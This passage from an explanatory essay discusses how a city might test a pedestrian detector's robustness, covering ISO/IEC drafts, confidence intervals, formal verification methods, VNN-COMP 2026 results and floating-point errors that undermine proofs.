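| Let an outsider choose some conditions and keep them secret | The developer's control over the test | The outsider's own choices |

The documentation rule doesn't prevent bad choices, but it lets people who took no part in the original work correct them. Recht and colleagues could rebuild ImageNet's test set only because its makers had described how they collected it. Engstrom and colleagues could then find the bias in the rebuilt set because they knew exactly how Recht's team had selected the images.

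The draft describes two ways to measure the drop. Testers can use pairs of images that differ only in the condition of interest, such as a dry street scene and the same scene with computer-generated rain, or they can collect separate sets in dry and wet weather. Suppose the detector misses 200 pedestrians in 10,000 dry images and 360 in 10,000 rainy ones, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. If the images are paired and 160 pedestrians are missed in both versions, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 1.9 points. With separate sets, it is about 1.1 to 2.1. The traffic office's limit was two points, so the paired images support the claim, but the separate sets do not, because their interval extends slightly past the limit.

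Pairs made by adding computer-generated rain to dry scenes allow a more precise comparison, but the added rain may not create reflections on the road, and the people in the scene won't have opened umbrellas. Separate sets of dry and rainy scenes contain real rain, but the people who go out in it may differ from those who cross on dry days. Testers have to decide which problem is worse for their purpose. Using both kinds of data would be sensible, with further investigation if the results disagree.

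A detector that is equally bad in all weather shows no drop in detection rate, so the city should also require a minimum detection rate in each condition. The draft counts a system as robust when the measured drop is below the threshold, so a system near the threshold can pass or fail by chance unless testers compare the threshold with a confidence bound on the drop.

The draft's rule about thresholds has a gap. Developers should normally set a threshold when they first specify the system. If they don't, they must set one during design and development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. By then they may know roughly how well the network does, and could choose a threshold it will meet while still setting it "in advance" of the official assessment. A city can close this gap by setting the threshold itself before it sees any results from the manufacturer.

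The drafters call only one technique "subjective". In it, people inspect which parts of an input influenced a network's output and decide whether they make sense. If the detector reports a pedestrian mainly because of the zebra stripes on the road, an inspector may conclude that it will fail where the paint has worn off. The drafters warn that each interpretation applies to only one input and that generalising from it amplifies the inspector's bias. They still include the technique among the statistical methods, which the 2021 report contrasted with subjective observation.

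## Whether formal proof avoids human judgement

People often offer mathematical proof as the objective alternative to testing. An inspector who studies one picture may draw the wrong conclusion about the next, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many pictures at once, and everyone who checks it correctly reaches the same verdict.

According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, the 2023 standard on formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The ISO/IEC proposal for that standard described properties that formal methods prove "on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". A proof about a set of frames covers every frame in that set, including any that a test on 10,000 frames would miss.

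### A proof by hand

People most often prove a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if every input within distance ε of *x* gets the same output as *x*. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel.

A very simple pedestrian detector might receive only two numbers, the brightness of the upper and lower halves of a picture. It computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5 and reports a pedestrian if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the two numbers change by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the new score is 1 + 2*d*₁ − *d*₂. If neither number changes by more than ε, the score falls most when *d*₁ = −ε and *d*₂ = ε, which lowers it by 3ε. The score therefore cannot fall below 1 − 3ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 1/3.

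That is a complete proof, and the limit is exact. If ε is 0.4, the input may change to (0.6, 0.9), which scores −0.2, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Engineers call such an input a counterexample.

### From two numbers to a real network

In a real network, the non-linear functions make the worst case harder to find. The most common one, ReLU, passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so each element is either on or off. As long as no element switches, the whole network behaves like the simple sum above. But a network with 300 such elements has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one.

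One approach uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. Engineers write the network and the permitted changes to an input as constraints, then have the solver search for a changed input that gets a different output. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver rules out every possibility, the network is locally robust at the original input. In the worst case, the search takes far too long.

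Abstract interpretation is faster because it calculates with whole ranges of values. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One element outputs *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a second element does the same with −*x*, and the final score is 1.5 minus both outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound doesn't settle whether the score can be negative. The score never actually falls below 0.5, because at least one output is always 0, but the calculation doesn't use this fact because it treats the outputs separately. Splitting the range of *x* at 0 gives the correct bound. If *x* is zero or more, the second output is 0 and the score is at least 0.5, and the same bound holds if *x* is zero or less. The best current tools work this way, calculating rough bounds and splitting the problem wherever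 the bounds are too loose.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verification tool sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A tool that is sound but incomplete may answer "unknown", and a complete one may run out of time. Neither result is evidence for or against the network. The city would have to decide whether to treat a frame with either result as a failure, test it another way or pay for more computing time.

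### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared their neural network verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

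| Network | Adjustable numbers | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
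| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by up to 1–15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to verify. The tool solved every problem on VGGNet16 but left 77 of the 200 problems on transformers undecided, though the transformers were nearly 2,000 times smaller, because they contain more complicated non-linear operations. The transformer problems were also harder than average, since the people who proposed them had removed the ones that a simple method could solve, and each had a time limit of 100 seconds. Even the largest network in the competition was tiny compared with the language models behind chatbots.

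Proof can also take a lot of computing time for networks trained to make it easier. One such network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could alter the correct answer. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on another 6.6%, so the true share lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. The disputed pedestrians at the crossing also produced a range, but more computing time could narrow this one without anyone changing their judgement.

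The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and another tool gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, though it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark can't show whether those proofs are right, because its makers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

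The organisers therefore included some problems with known answers to check the tools. In the longer term, they want the tools to output each proof in a form that other software can check.

### What people still have to choose

Local robustness requires a network to give the same output for similar inputs, even if that output is wrong. If the detector misses a cyclist in the original frame, a proof of local robustness shows that it will also miss the cyclist in every similar frame. ISO/IEC note that a stability criterion depends on knowing the expected output beforehand. For a street scene, that usually means a person has labelled it.

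Someone also has to choose ε, because mathematics alone can't determine the right value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 allows any picture to become uniform grey, including both a crowded street and an empty one. No detector that tells those two pictures apart could then be locally robust at both. The competition's image benchmarks often use values between 1/255 and 8/255. Changes that small are hard to see, but they aren't necessarily the changes that will occur in a camera's images.

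A raindrop on the lens might change a few hundred pixels by 0.4 each, far more than an ε of 2/255, or about 0.008, allows. The set of images within that distance excludes the raindrop but includes countless patterns of faint noise that no weather will produce. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel would also exceed the limit wherever a dark coat meets a bright wall, though a person would hardly notice. Choosing the distance measure is the same kind of judgement as choosing the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

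The guarantee also applies only near the chosen picture. If the city proves local robustness for 10,000 frames, the next frame from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 of the small neighbourhoods the proofs cover. ISO/IEC acknowledge this drawback. The city could draw the frames at random and estimate what share of future frames would be locally robust, but that would be a statistical argument, even though the result for each sampled frame is proved.

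Global robustness avoids the problem by covering all valid inputs. This is feasible for the aircraft network because its five inputs describe the aircraft's state, and an engineer can state which values are possible. Nobody can specify the valid inputs for a network that takes a million pixels, because that would require an exact definition of which pictures contain a pedestrian, and such a definition would make the network largely unnecessary.

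Some of the properties in Part 2 still need expert judgement after the calculation. A relevance property ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, for example to check that a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. ISO/IEC warn that experts may disagree about whether a ranking is acceptable, and suggest that a protocol could settle such conflicts by vote. This is very close to how disagreements between human judges of translations are resolved.

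### Stable but not robust, robust but not stable

A specification suitable for formal proof may still describe the wrong property. Local robustness is a form of stability, which according to ISO/IEC concerns a system's behaviour "independently of its performance". A detector that always reports "no pedestrian" would therefore pass a proof of local robustness for any perturbation size ε.

Less obviously, a detector can be unstable and still keep its level of performance. Suppose it finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians in clean video. After someone adds noise to the same video, it misses 15 of those 980 but finds 15 of the 20 it had missed before. Its output has changed for 30 people, yet it still finds 980. Whether an engineer calls this detector robust depends on whether they require stable output or a steady detection rate.

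Stability is still a useful indicator for a network that is already accurate. If the network is right about a frame and provably stable around it, it is right about the whole neighbourhood. But a proof of stability does not show that the network is accurate, so its accuracy has to be tested.

### When the computer rounds differently

Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In a common format called single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting first gives the right answer, 1. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

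Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a claimed proof. They took 32 pictures from each of two datasets, all of which a complete verification tool had declared robust, and ran the networks with five different methods of calculation. They dimmed each picture until the tool could only just prove it robust, then searched for small changes within the permitted distance. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a picture that the running network classified differently, which the tool's proof had ruled out. The number of such cases varied with the method of calculation, from eight out of 64 for the best method to 32 for a fast but less precise one.

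*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test pictures, so the failures do not depend on the artificial dimming. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on computers that round or order their sums in a particular way. Every verification tool they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Verifying with exact numbers would not help, because the network at the crossing would still round.

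Rain is unlikely to produce an input so close to the cut-off that rounding changes the outcome, so these failures matter mainly when someone is attacking the system or has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary does not guarantee protection against these failures. They suggest restricting the network to coarse numbers, so that rounding can remove any differences between computers. A tool can also allow for the rounding errors of one particular implementation, but then the proof applies only to that implementation, and the city has to check that its camera uses it.

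The competition's organisers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. In 2026 they ran every counterexample with fixed versions of the software, which makes their decisions reproducible. Ladner and colleagues concede that this cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

### Proofs about more realistic changes

Formal proof still relies on human choices, but its defenders rightly point out that a formal specification puts those choices in writing. Part 2 requires a stability criterion to state at least the domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. A critic who thinks a perturbation bound of 2/255 is too small can run the tool again with 4/255. A field trial with a detailed protocol also lets critics change the choices and test again, but an engineer's private sense that the detector "copes" with bad weather does not.

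The specification can also describe changes that occur on a street. Suppose a cloud darkens both halves of the picture in the two-number example by the same amount, *b*. The score falls by 2*b* − *b* = *b*. The lower half starts at 0.5 and turns black when *b* reaches 0.5, so the score stays at 0.5 or above. The detector is therefore provably robust to any such darkening up to 0.5, whereas the limit for arbitrary changes was 1/3. A more realistic set of inputs can be easier to handle because it leaves out combinations that never occur.

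Researchers have extended this idea to real images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a method that treats the rotation angle, shift or colour change as an extra input to the network, so that existing tools can handle it. Another method derives exact limits on the image from a range of camera positions, but it allows only a rotation combined with a shift. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns how a flat surface appears distorted when the camera's viewpoint changes.

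The ranges can still be very small. In the competition's benchmark on indoor objects, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a pole at the crossing would move much further in a light wind.

Snow is harder, because nobody has a simple formula for how it changes a picture. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a second network to generate altered versions of a picture, for example with different weather or lighting, and then proving that the first network handles everything the second can generate within a stated range. The competition includes a simple version of this with slanted handwritten digits. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner proved 64 of the 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other eight. A proof of this kind for the crossing would cover only snow as the second network generates it,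 so someone would have to compare the generated snow with recordings of real snow.

If the city and the manufacturer agree on the specification, the software and the hardware, a correct proof settles whether the network meets the specification, which two technicians watching recordings can't do. But the city may still doubt that the specified snow, darkness and camera movement match those on its street, and it needs measurements from the street to find out.
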